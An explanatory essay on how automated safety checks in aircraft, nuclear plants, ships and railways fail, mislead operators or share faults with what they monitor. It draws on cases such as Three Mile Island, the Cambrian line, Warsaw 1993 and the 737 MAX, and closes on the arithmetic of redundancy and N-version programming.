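# Automation that checks its own actions: how the checks fail, mislead and get bypassed

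## How automation checks its own work

A self-check is an automated test of whether a system's own action, data or state is correct. Aircraft, ships, railway signals, hospital pumps and nuclear plants all have such checks, usually many. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) lists 455 warnings and caution alerts for the Boeing 747 and 188 for the older 707. The results go to an operator, the person who runs or supervises the system, such as a pilot, nurse or railway signaller. The operator often cannot see the equipment and has little other information about its state.

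Wiener and Curry counted both autopilots and warning systems, such as a warning horn, as automation. An autopilot takes over control while the pilot monitors it, whereas a warning system takes over monitoring and checks on the pilot. A cockpit can have a lot of one kind of automation and very little of the other.

### One check, from command to response

Retractable landing gear illustrates the parts of a check. In many Cessna and Piper light aircraft, moving the gear handle down closes a switch that starts an electric motor, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for mechanics (FAA, 2022). The motor drives a hydraulic pump, which pushes fluid into the cylinders that swing out the three legs. When all three are down and locked, limit switches turn the pump off. The handle position is the commanded state, meaning what the pilot told the system to do, and the position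 of the legs is the actual state.

Each landing gear leg must be locked once it is extended, because it hangs from a pivot and would fold under the aircraft's weight if nothing held it. On many designs, a hinged brace straightens just past its centre point and keeps the leg rigid. A leg can be fully extended but not locked, and collapse on landing. A sensor that measured only how far the leg had travelled would be using that distance as a proxy, or substitute measure, for whether the leg was locked.

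The US rule for airliners, *§ 25.729 Retracting mechanism* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires manufacturers who use switches to position them and couple them to the landing gear mechanism so that they cannot indicate "down and locked" when the gear is not fully extended. Manufacturers may put the switches where the lock itself operates them.

A sensor reading has to be compared with a reference. One required alert uses the handle position as its reference and must warn the crew whenever the gear position disagrees with it. The warning horn needs a different reference because it is meant for a pilot who never moved the handle. It has to sound when someone is about to land with the gear unlocked, but no instrument measures the intention to land. According to the FAA handbook for pilots, manufacturers normally use throttle position, flap position or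 airspeed instead. These are also proxies, and they cause problems later on.

The system then reports the result of the comparison. Many aircraft have three green landing gear lights, one for each leg, and some add a red or amber light for gear that is moving or unsafe. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Landing Gear Retracting Mechanism* (2011), a guidance document for manufacturers, recommends that each green light come on only when its own leg is secure for landing.

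The last step is the crew's response. The horn must sound early enough for them to lock the gear or go around, meaning abandon the landing and climb away. A missing green light is harder to interpret because a dead bulb and an unlocked leg look the same from the pilot's seat. Some lights therefore have a press-to-test feature, and the bulbs are often interchangeable, so a pilot can swap in one that works.

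This last step can fail even when the problem is minor. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a gear light failed to come on. According to Wiener and Curry, the captain and first officer removed the lamp fitting to inspect it and had trouble putting it back. Meanwhile, the autopilot had disengaged. The cockpit voice recorder picked up the chime of an altitude alert, but nobody acted on it, and the aircraft flew into the Everglades.

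### Four outcomes

A check can come out in four ways, depending on whether the danger is real and whether the alarm sounds. For the gear horn they are these:

| | Landing with the gear unlocked | No such danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Horn sounds** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Horn is silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

When the horn is silent, the pilot cannot tell whether all is well or the horn has missed a problem without checking something else. The signal the designer chooses for "all well" affects whether a fault in the warning device is noticed. If a green light indicates safety, a burnt-out bulb causes a false alarm, which is a nuisance but visible, whereas a broken horn goes unnoticed when silence indicates safety. The broken horn is a latent failure, a fault that stays hidden until someone needs the part.

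Wiener and Curry collected cases that fit the table. In one miss, a crew setting up an inertial navigation system, which tracks position from the aircraft's own motion, entered a northern latitude when they were in the southern hemisphere. Neither the system nor the crew caught the error until after takeoff, and the crew had to fly back because they could not reset the equipment in the air. In a false alarm at Denver in 1976, a Texas International DC-9 had reached about 150 knots on its takeoff run when the stall warning began to shake the control column, although airspeed and pitch were normal. The crew had met spurious stall warnings on takeoff before, but they had only a moment to decide and rejected the takeoff. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, with severe damage and some injuries.

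A correct warning does not always prevent an accident. In 1978 an Allegheny Airlines jet approached Rochester, New York, far too fast. Its ground proximity warning system, which alerts the crew when the plane is dangerously close to terrain or descending unsafely, went off three times. The captain continued the landing, crossed the runway threshold 61 knots above the correct speed and overran the far end.

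Two rates describe a check's performance. The hit rate is the share of dangerous occasions on which the alarm sounds (hits divided by hits plus misses). The false-alarm rate is the share of safe occasions on which it sounds (false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct silences). Setting an alarm to sound more readily tends to raise both rates. Where real danger is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false.

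### Three ways to let the operator down

Some checks malfunction. In March 1979 a Swift Aire Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, left Los Angeles with an automatic device that sensed loss of engine power and feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the wind to cut drag. The manufacturer intended the device to stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the right propeller although the right engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was still driving the aircraft, and the plane came down in the Pacific with loss of life. Wiener and Curry pointed out that the device had triggered the error it was meant to prevent.

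Operators bypass other checks. Older US rules required the landing gear horn to sound whenever a pilot closed a throttle with the gear not locked down. This suited piston-engined aircraft, but jet crews pull back the thrust at the start of a descent, at heights where nobody would lower the wheels. The FAA's *Landing Gear Aural Warning* (1991) reports that crews cancelled the horn at once, which left them with no warning just before landing if the gear was still not locked down. The horn was a nuisance alarm, meaning one that is false, or correct but useless at that moment.

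The FAA rewrote the rule to require a warning when a crew tries to land with the landing gear unlocked, and let manufacturers decide how to provide it. The agency had planned to ban manual shut-offs, but commenters objected that no design would eliminate every nuisance warning. It then allowed shut-offs that crews could not operate by accident or out of habit. Its 2011 guidance adds that a silenced horn should be obvious to the crew.

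The remaining kind of failure is harder to see, because nothing has broken and nobody has cheated. The check works as designed, but it reports, or implies by its silence, that all is well when it is not. During the same rule change, an aircraft manufacturer asked for permission to silence the horn as soon as the crew moved the handle down, without waiting for the gear to lock. If a leg then jammed halfway, the horn would stay quiet even though it was in working order, and the aircraft could be about to land on two wheels. The FAA refused because the horn exists to catch gear failures as well as crew mistakes. It also found a similar gap in its own old rule, which tied the horn to standard throttle and flap settings. A crew approaching with one engine out might use neither setting, and the horn would not sound.

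Checks that fail and checks that mislead need different repairs. A mechanic can find a broken hose, but no inspection will find a fault in a horn wired to the handle, because the horn is working as designed. The only remedy is to measure something else. Misleading checks are harder to separate from bypassed ones, since the horn that jet crews kept cancelling was also working as designed, and they learned to cancel it because of that design.

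### How the subject arose

By 1980 cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate most of what pilots did. More than half of aircraft accidents were attributed to human error, and many engineers hoped to prevent such errors by automating the human's role. Wiener and Curry, writing for NASA, replied that the question was no longer whether a function could be automated but whether it should be, and suspected that cockpits might already be automated beyond the best level. They judged the ground proximity warning very favourably, even taking its false alarms into account. Their discussion of alarms was mostly a list of open questions: why alarms go unheeded, when an operator will check that an alarm is valid, and whether "smart" alarms that filter out the obvious false ones will need logic too complicated for anyone to check. They also guessed that moderately reliable equipment might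 be the most dangerous, because people would trust it even though it still needed watching. Later experiments on how far people rely on automation tested such guesses.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which draws mainly on process plants, makes the classic argument. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate their work, but leave them the tasks that could not be automated and the job of monitoring the machine. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where very little happens effectively for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but someone must still notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions one by one if it decides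 faster than they can and weighs more variables, so they can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge also warned in 1983 that a control system can compensate for a fault and so hide it until it can no longer be controlled. This happened to a China Airlines 747 in February 1985, when it lost its rightmost engine near California and began to roll right. The autopilot compensated by steering left. The pilot had his hands off the controls while he looked for the cause, and he missed the few signs that the autopilot was compensating. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft dropped out of control, and the pilot recovered it at 9,500 feet. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and that designers should check the effects of an action unless a fixed sequence is essential, because such a check makes no assumption about how the operator chose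 to achieve them.

The paper still draws replies. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the same criticism to the field of human factors, arguing that most of the field's remedies work because of the human variability it tries to control.

The China Airlines case comes from Sheridan and Nadler (2006), *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, written at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center to inform the next generation of air traffic systems. They summarised 38 events (the abstract has 37), from airliners and a cruise ship to Three Mile Island and a hospital morphine pump, and sorted the causes under design, procedure, management and training. They concluded that almost every case resulted from poor design of the joint human-machine system rather than random failure of the human or the machine. The summaries paraphrase other people's accounts,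 and Sheridan and Nadler acknowledge that the causes are a matter of judgment. Several events have little to do with automation, including the Concorde crash of 2000, where they note that automation did not contribute.

### What an accident report can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on failed checks comes from accident investigations. Investigators can often use recorders, wreckage and interviews to establish a sequence of events, such as a hose breaking, a propeller feathering and the crew shutting down the other engine. One such sequence is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen. Sometimes investigators also find precursors. After the Nord 262 accident, they learned that uncommanded feathering was not unusual on that type of aircraft.

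People who agree on the sequence of events in a crash can still disagree about its cause. Wiener and Curry classified the Everglades crash as a failure to monitor. Sheridan and Nadler, citing the same official report, classified it as a change in the automation that nobody communicated to the pilot, and considered poor feedback a major factor. For the 1995 crash of an American Airlines 757 near Cali, Colombia, they listed seven possible explanations for the link between two undisputed events, ranging from pilot error to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Their review also describes hindsight bias, people's tendency to remember being more confident of an outcome than they were before it happened. This bias can affect anyone who reads a report knowing that the aircraft crashed.

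The larger gap is that accidents sample only the occasions when things went wrong. They include misses, false alarms that led to harm and hits that crews ignored. They leave out nearly all the hits that worked, because a crew that hears the horn and lowers the wheels lands normally and nobody investigates. They also leave out every correct silence. Without those numbers nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, and a check with a hundred reported failures may still almost always succeed. Error reports collected in ordinary operation help only partly. Bainbridge noted that people report some kinds of error more readily than others, dispute where an error began, and hesitate to publish figures that are so hard to interpret.

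Evidence that a check succeeds has to come from experiments, logs of every alarm, or accident rates before and after a device is introduced. Wiener and Curry reported a dramatic worldwide fall in collisions with terrain after the United States mandated the ground proximity warning in 1974, and added that nobody could know how many aircraft and lives it had saved. The fall suggests that the device helped, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in aviation over the same years.

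## Checks that measure the command instead of the result

A command usually passes through several parts before it has any effect, as it does between the landing gear handle and the legs of a light aircraft. A designer can put a sensor anywhere along that chain, but it will detect only faults that occur before that point in the chain. A light wired to the handle would show the handle's position correctly even if the pump had failed. If the light were wired to the motor instead, it would show that the motor had failed but not that a leg had jammed.

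Sensing the command is easy because the electrical signal already exists and the designer only has to connect a lamp to it. Some electronic checklists do much the same by sensing the position of a switch. Ordinary testing will not expose the weakness, since the light always matches the signal. The light also matches the equipment during normal operation, so operators have good reason to trust it until the equipment fails to respond.

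### Three Mile Island, 1979

At the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a relief valve a signal to close. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that kept the pressure steady in the high-pressure water cooling the reactor core. It opened if the pressure rose too far. The control room got the light after the valve stuck open about a year before the accident.

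On 28 March 1979 the water that removed heat from the reactor's coolant stopped flowing. The coolant grew hotter and expanded, the pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, about 100 above normal, and the relief valve opened as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell. The control system sent the signal to close it, and the light showed that the signal had been sent, but the valve stayed open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators relied on the light, believed the valve had closed and did not heed other indications. Coolant escaped for more than two hours.

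The pressure and the water level together contradicted the light. If the valve had been shut and the system had been filling with water, the pressure should have risen with the level in the pressurizer. Instead the pressure fell while the level rose. A hole at the top of the pressurizer explains both readings. Steam escapes and the pressure drops, which lets the hot water around the core start to boil. The steam that forms there pushes water up into the pressurizer. The gauge was right about the pressurizer, but the operators were using it to judge how much water was in the whole system, which it no longer showed. They had never been specifically trained on the dangers of boiling in the core.

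Their training had instead taught them to hold the water in the pressurizer at a specified level. They worried that the plant was "going solid", or filling with water and losing its cushion of steam. The emergency pumps had started automatically, and the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core stood above the water for long periods and suffered severe damage. The two mistaken beliefs supported each other, because someone who thinks the valve is shut has little reason to suspect a leak, and without a leak, a high water level looks like too much water.

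Better evidence was hard to find in that control room. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Several instruments went off scale, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The plant's written procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until the operators closed a second valve, called the block valve.

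The light was only one cause of the accident. The President's Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the emergency pumps. In September 1977, a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The water level there rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they trusted the level. That reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, the block valve was shut after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could well uncover the core, but nobody passed clear instructions on to other plants. A light that showed the valve's real position would not have corrected the operators'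 ideas about water level, but it would have revealed the leak, which they could have stopped by closing one valve.

### The Cambrian line, 2017

A display can also show the actual state at first and later stop doing so. This happened on the Cambrian lines in Wales, where trains have run without lineside signals since 2011. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to proceed and the maximum speed for each stretch of track. The driver sees that speed on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces it. In October 2017 the limits included seven temporary ones, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming.

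Signallers entered the temporary limits at a terminal in the Machynlleth control centre. A server sent the entries to the radio block centre, which reported back what it had stored. The server then compared the two and marked each limit on the signallers' screen with a green flag if they matched and a red flag if they did not. This is the right comparison because it checks the commanded state against the actual one.

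Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits from its memory but kept the permanent ones, so the server had to send the temporary limits again. This time the server did not send them. In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) traced the failure to a thread, a part of the server's program that runs alongside others and does a particular job. The thread had stopped, probably because it had tried to read a corrupted database.

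The same thread also updated the signallers' screen. The terminal received new information about the limits only when the thread sent a change. Because the thread had stopped, the terminal still showed out-of-date green flags from before the restart, when all seven limits had been in force.

Several checks stood between this fault and the trains, and all of them failed to catch it:

- The signallers had to compare the screen with a printed list of the limits before letting trains run. The two matched, because both described the situation before the restart.
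- The button that released the system for service should have stayed inactive if the server found any discrepancy. With the thread stopped, it became active anyway.
- Messages every half second confirmed that the server could still communicate with the terminal and with the radio block centre. Both links were healthy. Nothing monitored the thread that connected them.
- An error message, "unknown exception", would have appeared for a short time on a terminal in the equipment room. Staff did not normally work in that room, and neither their training nor the manual mentioned the message.

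The one visible clue was how the flags came back after the restart. Normally they turned red, disappeared and came back green one at a time as the server verified each limit. Later tests showed that with this fault they all came back green at once. Nobody had told the signallers to watch for the sequence, and RAIB found no evidence that they noticed anything unusual. Service resumed at about 23:19.

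Passenger trains started running at 07:17 the next morning. Three crossed the affected stretch and their drivers reported nothing. The rules required drivers to read about temporary limits in a weekly notice and to report any that were missing from the cab display. At about 10:02 a fourth train went through a 30 km/h (19 mph) limit near Barmouth at roughly 80 km/h (50 mph), and its driver then reported a fault. Nobody was hurt, but the limit was there to protect people on a level crossing. Someone there who can see 200 metres of track has 24 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h, but only 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

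Drivers had the limits on paper, but they were not a fully independent safeguard. RAIB pointed out that railway staff rely heavily on the speed shown in the cab, which may override what they remember from the notice. The three drivers who said nothing either took the missing limit on the screen as evidence that there was no limit or had forgotten it, and the report does not establish which.

European standards grade safety functions from level 1 to level 4, and level 4 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Speed limits had to meet level 4, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed the server only to level 2 and relied on the signallers' comparison to make up the difference. The comparison could do this only if the screen showed what the radio block centre actually held. The written requirements specified a screen that constantly showed the actual status, but they did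 not state that this information had to reach the screen by a different route from the one used to send the limits out. The software team, working in Spain from specifications that colleagues in France had prepared, probably did not know that the route mattered. The test meant to validate the display would not have revealed a stopped thread.

Investigators know more about how the screen misled people than about why the thread stopped. While trying to restore the service, staff deleted the database and overwrote logs that might have shown why it stopped, so the corrupted database remains only the probable cause. Engineers later built a replica of the system and reproduced what had happened in Wales by stopping the thread. No other failure they tried produced the same result.

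To get the line working again that afternoon, staff typed in all the limits by hand and sent out a test train at reduced speed, while its driver confirmed that each limit appeared in the cab. This checked what the driver received, whereas the old check had covered only what a screen in the control centre showed. Machynlleth at first required the same procedure after every restart. It later replaced the test train with a second restart, during which staff used a separate data logger to verify what the server had sent, and added a daily check that trains were receiving the limits. RAIB also recommended a technical solution that would remove the need for such procedures. Stewart (2024), writing for the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, listed that recommendation as closed.

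### Warsaw, 1993

In the two previous cases, a person read the indication and decided what to do. On an Airbus A320, the result of one check controls the machinery directly. The crew cannot use some of the devices that slow the aircraft until its systems detect that it has landed.

An interlock blocks an action until certain conditions hold. This one exists because ground spoilers and thrust reversers are useful on a runway but could bring the aircraft down in flight. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards.

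No single instrument measures whether an aircraft has landed, so the A320 inferred it from the load on the shock-absorbing struts of its two main landing gear legs and from how fast the wheels were turning. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers would rise if both struts were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both struts were compressed. The report's narrative gives the condition for the wheel brakes as a wheel speed of 72 knots, but its technical description gives it as a fraction of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

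Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as a storm front crossed the airport. Aircraft ahead had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their airline's manual allowed. They also banked slightly to the right to counter an expected crosswind, but the wind had swung round behind them. The right wheels touched first, on a wet runway 2,800 metres long. Because of the extra speed, the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the left strut did not compress enough to count as landed for another nine seconds.

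| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance along runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main gear touches down | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 4 | Crew select full reverse thrust | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 9 | Left strut registers the landing | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 11 | Spoilers fully raised | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 14 | Reversers reach full available power | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
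| 31 | Aircraft leaves the end of the runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |

The wheel speeds did not release the spoilers any sooner. The tyres were probably aquaplaning, or riding on a film of water, from early in the landing, and lightly loaded tyres spin up slowly on water. The wet runway therefore delayed the evidence that the aircraft had landed, when braking was most urgent. The pilot tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact, found they did not work and asked his colleague for help. The brakes began to act about four seconds after the left strut compressed. The aircraft ran off the runway and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. One pilot and one passenger died.

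During the nine seconds of waiting, the aircraft covered 755 metres and slowed by only 16 knots, compared with 40 knots in the next nine seconds. The Main Commission calculated that, at its average deceleration, the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway than it had. That is less than half the distance it covered during the wait, so the delay mattered. But the aircraft might not have stopped in time even without the interlock, because the wheel brakes would have had little grip during those seconds on a wet runway with so little weight on the tyres.

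The Main Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. The tailwind was about 18 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10, and the cockpit instruments displayed it. The crew landed fast and far along the runway, and they could still have abandoned the landing. The Commission added that design features of the aircraft had limited the use of its brakes, and found that the crew had no way to override the interlock in an emergency. It recommended that the manufacturer analyse whether crews could be given an override.

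An override would have to rely on the pilots to know when they had landed, and on this flight they misjudged it too. The bump of the right landing gear made them wrongly think both sides were down. Using an override at that point would probably have done no harm, since the spoilers would have pressed the aircraft onto the runway it was already touching. If the pilots had made the same mistake a few metres above the runway, the spoilers could have made the aircraft drop.

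### What it costs to sense the actual state

All three accidents are reasons to measure closer to the result. At Three Mile Island that would have meant a sensor on the relief valve, but such a sensor can also stick or break. If it wrongly showed the valve open, operators would look for a leak that did not exist, and if it wrongly showed the valve closed, they would be as misled as the operators in 1979 and more confident. Keeping the old light beside the new one would reveal a disagreement, but operators would still have to work out whether the valve or the sensor had failed. Even a perfect position sensor would miss a valve that had closed but did not seal.

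Where a check combines several sensors, the designer also has to choose which kind of mistake to accept. Suppose each of two sensors wrongly indicates "landed" on one occasion in 1,000, wrongly indicates "in the air" equally often, and fails independently of the other. If the interlock needs both sensors to indicate a landing, it will release the spoilers in flight about once in a million occasions, but it will block them on the ground about twice in 1,000. If either sensor is enough, the two rates are swapped. Designers who fear a release in flight more than a late release on the runway will require both, as the A320's did for the reversers. That requirement delayed the reversers in Warsaw even though no sensor had failed, because the struts were correctly registering too little load.

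Adding a sensor does not remove the choice between raising the spoilers promptly on landing and guarding against their release in flight. The A320 in Warsaw had a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. It recorded zero from the first contact until the left strut compressed, apart from one reading of two feet. If the interlock had accepted that reading as an alternative sign of landing, the spoilers might have risen several seconds earlier, but an altimeter that wrongly read zero at 1,000 feet could then have released them in the air. If the interlock had required the altimeter reading in addition to the struts, it would have been safer in flight but just as slow in Warsaw.

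RAIB described two additions to the Cambrian line's system that would have prevented the loss of the limits. The server could have used separate paths to send limits out and bring reports back, or a monitor could have checked that the thread was still working. Both require more software, and a monitor that raised false alarms would stop trains unnecessarily.

On a French high-speed line that was to use the same server, signallers had no terminal for temporary limits. After each restart, they would have had to ask track maintenance staff elsewhere to verify the limits and release the system. To avoid this, the engineers changed the radio block centre to store the limits in memory that survived a restart, so it did not need to reload them and nobody had to check that it had. The same change was possible on the Cambrian line, even after it opened, but Ansaldo STS considered it unnecessary because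 the signallers were already checking the screen.

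## Checks that share the fault they are meant to catch

When one software thread stopped on the Cambrian line, speed limits no longer reached the trains, and the screen that should have shown they were missing froze. The screen was not independent, meaning that a fault in the system it checked could also affect the screen. Engineers usually try to get independence through redundancy, installing two or more sensors or computers, called channels, for a job that one could do.

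With two channels, a computer can compare the readings and raise an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount, but it cannot tell which reading is wrong. With three, it can use voting, which means taking the majority or median and rejecting the outlier. Suppose three sensors measure an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and they read 4, 5 and 19 degrees. The average is about 9, which is probably wrong whatever has happened. The median is 5, which is right if the third sensor has failed. But if the true angle is 19 degrees, the computer has rejected the only working sensor.

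### The arithmetic of shared failures

The example of the two landing sensors assumed independent failures, so errors with a one-in-1,000 chance coincided only once in a million. Suppose instead that two channels each fail on one flight in 1,000, but 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel. These common-cause failures occur on 0.05 × 0.001 of flights, or 50 in a million. The remaining failures coincide by chance on 0.00095 × 0.00095 of flights, or just under one in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly fifty times the rate for independent channels.

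| | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One channel fails | 1,000 per million flights | 1,000 per million flights |
| Two channels fail together | 1 per million | about 51 per million |
| Three channels fail together | 0.001 per million | about 50 per million |

A third channel therefore makes almost no difference to the total once some failures are shared. Cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1% would help far more, bringing the rate for two channels down to about 11 in a million. But the shared portion is hard to know, because a manufacturer can get a good estimate of how often one channel fails by testing it on a bench, but those tests don't show how often two would fail together. The 5% here is only an illustration.

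### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Its autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. The autopilot also kept its own estimate by dead reckoning, which calculates position from a known starting point and the ship's heading and speed since then. Dead reckoning does not account for wind and current pushing a ship sideways. An alarm was supposed to sound if the two positions moved too far apart.

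The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose within about an hour of departure. The receiver beeped briefly, displayed "DR" in small letters and switched to dead reckoning, using the ship's compass and speed log. The autopilot's own dead reckoning used the same compass and log, so both positions missed the sideways drift by the same amount. The difference between them stayed near zero, and the alarm did not sound. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to check for that mark.

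The ship ran aground near Nantucket about 34 hours after leaving port, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The officers had plotted the ship's position regularly throughout the voyage, but they used the same GPS receiver as the alarm, so neither check was independent of it. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which found the ship's position from radio stations on shore. Comparing its readings with the GPS positions would have exposed the error.

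The alarm was reasonable for a receiver that either worked or stopped, but it could not detect one that replaced its satellite position with an estimate and kept transmitting.

### Two frozen vanes and one that worked

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, as XL Airways flight 888T. The airline was returning the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems before the handover. One of these was meant to prevent a stall, the loss of lift when the angle of attack grows too large. As the aircraft slows, its computers should limit how far the pilot can raise the nose.

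The A320 measures angle of attack with three vanes on the outside of the fuselage. French investigators found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water before repainting it, a few days before the flight, without protecting the vanes. Water got inside two of them and froze during the flight, fixing both at almost the same angle. The third vane still turned freely, and it correctly registered the rising angle when the crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test its low-speed protection. The computers rejected that reading because the two frozen vanes agreed with each other.

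The protection therefore did not activate. The computers also used the false angle to calculate the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays, so those speeds were too low. A stall warning did sound, because it still received data from the working vane. The pilots applied full power, but the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, had moved to its full nose-up setting as the aircraft slowed. The nose rose steeply, the pilots lost control, and the aircraft fell into the sea, killing all seven people on board. The investigators also criticised the decision to try the test at low altitude, where there was little room to recover if the protection failed.

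A rule that took the highest of the three readings would have kept the protection working on this flight, where the A320 rejected its only good vane. It would also have let any single vane that read too high push the nose down. Something close to that had happened seven weeks earlier to another Airbus, a Qantas A330 over the Indian Ocean. According to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space-weather centre, one of that aircraft's three air data units produced brief false spikes in its angle-of-attack readings. Although the other two units were working, two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got past the flight control software, which commanded a nose-down movement that injured more than 100 passengers. Australian investigators blamed the faulty unit and a limitation in the software.

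### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side. A flight control function called MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down if the angle grew too large while the pilot was flying manually with the flaps up. MCAS used the reading from one vane at a time and did not compare the two.

On 29 October 2018 the left vane on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots kept raising it, before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false reading from the left vane activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

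Boeing intended the aircraft to have a standard alert for disagreement between the vanes, but the display software activated it only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Most buyers, including Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, had not. Boeing engineers discovered the error in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and the company postponed the fix to a later software update.

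In the air, the alert would have told the pilots only that the vanes disagreed, not that MCAS was acting on one of them. The Lion Air crew's manuals did not describe MCAS, and the crew already had warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Indonesian investigators gave more weight to how the alert could have helped on the ground. The same vane had caused trouble on the aircraft's previous flight, and a record of the disagreement could have led mechanics to the vane before the next departure.

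Boeing's redesign compares the readings from the two vanes and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. Two sensors are enough because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so the software does not have to identify which sensor is wrong. This would not work for a computer that has to keep moving the controls, which is why the A320 needs a way to choose a replacement.

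### One flight plan, two computers

A spare computer protects against a broken part in the main one, but not against a software bug they share if both receive the input that triggers it. This happened on 28 August 2023 at NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control.

NATS used a computer to convert incoming flight plans into data for its controllers, with an identical computer on standby. One plan that morning was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two navigation points with the code DVL, Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software had to extract the part of the route that crossed British airspace. It found the entry point, but the airline's filed route did not include the exit point, so the software searched for the next point after the exit, which was Deauville. It matched the code to Devils Lake instead, which put the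 end of the British section before its beginning.

The software could not process this and shut itself down to avoid passing false data to controllers. The standby computer took over, received the same plan, made the same match and shut down too. Both computers had stopped within 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. Staff had to enter plans by hand, NATS restricted traffic, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

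The system had handled more than 15 million flight plans before this one. That record is good evidence that dangerous inputs are rare, but not that the backup will survive one. For this kind of fault, the shared portion in the arithmetic above is 100%. Stopping was a defensible response to a route that made no sense, since wrong data could have endangered aircraft. The software could have set the plan aside for a person to examine and continued with the rest, but its designers had not provided for that in this case.

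### Do separately written programs fail separately?

An obvious remedy is to have different teams write the programs. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed this idea in the 1970s as N-version programming. Several teams work from one specification without consulting one another, and the system takes a vote among their programs' outputs. Estimates of the method's reliability often assumed that the programs would fail independently.

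John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate reference program.

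Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, two or more versions failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, multiple failures would have occurred on only about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with very high statistical confidence.

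In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave a mathematical reason to expect separately written programs to fail together more often than if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so programs tend to fail on the same ones, even if the teams neither copied each other nor made the same mistake. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. One program's overall failure rate is the average of θ, and the rate at which two programs fail together is the average of θ². If failures were independent, the joint rate would be the square of the average of θ. The actual rate is higher by the variance of θ, which is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one program in ten fails on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000, and two fail together on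 one in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

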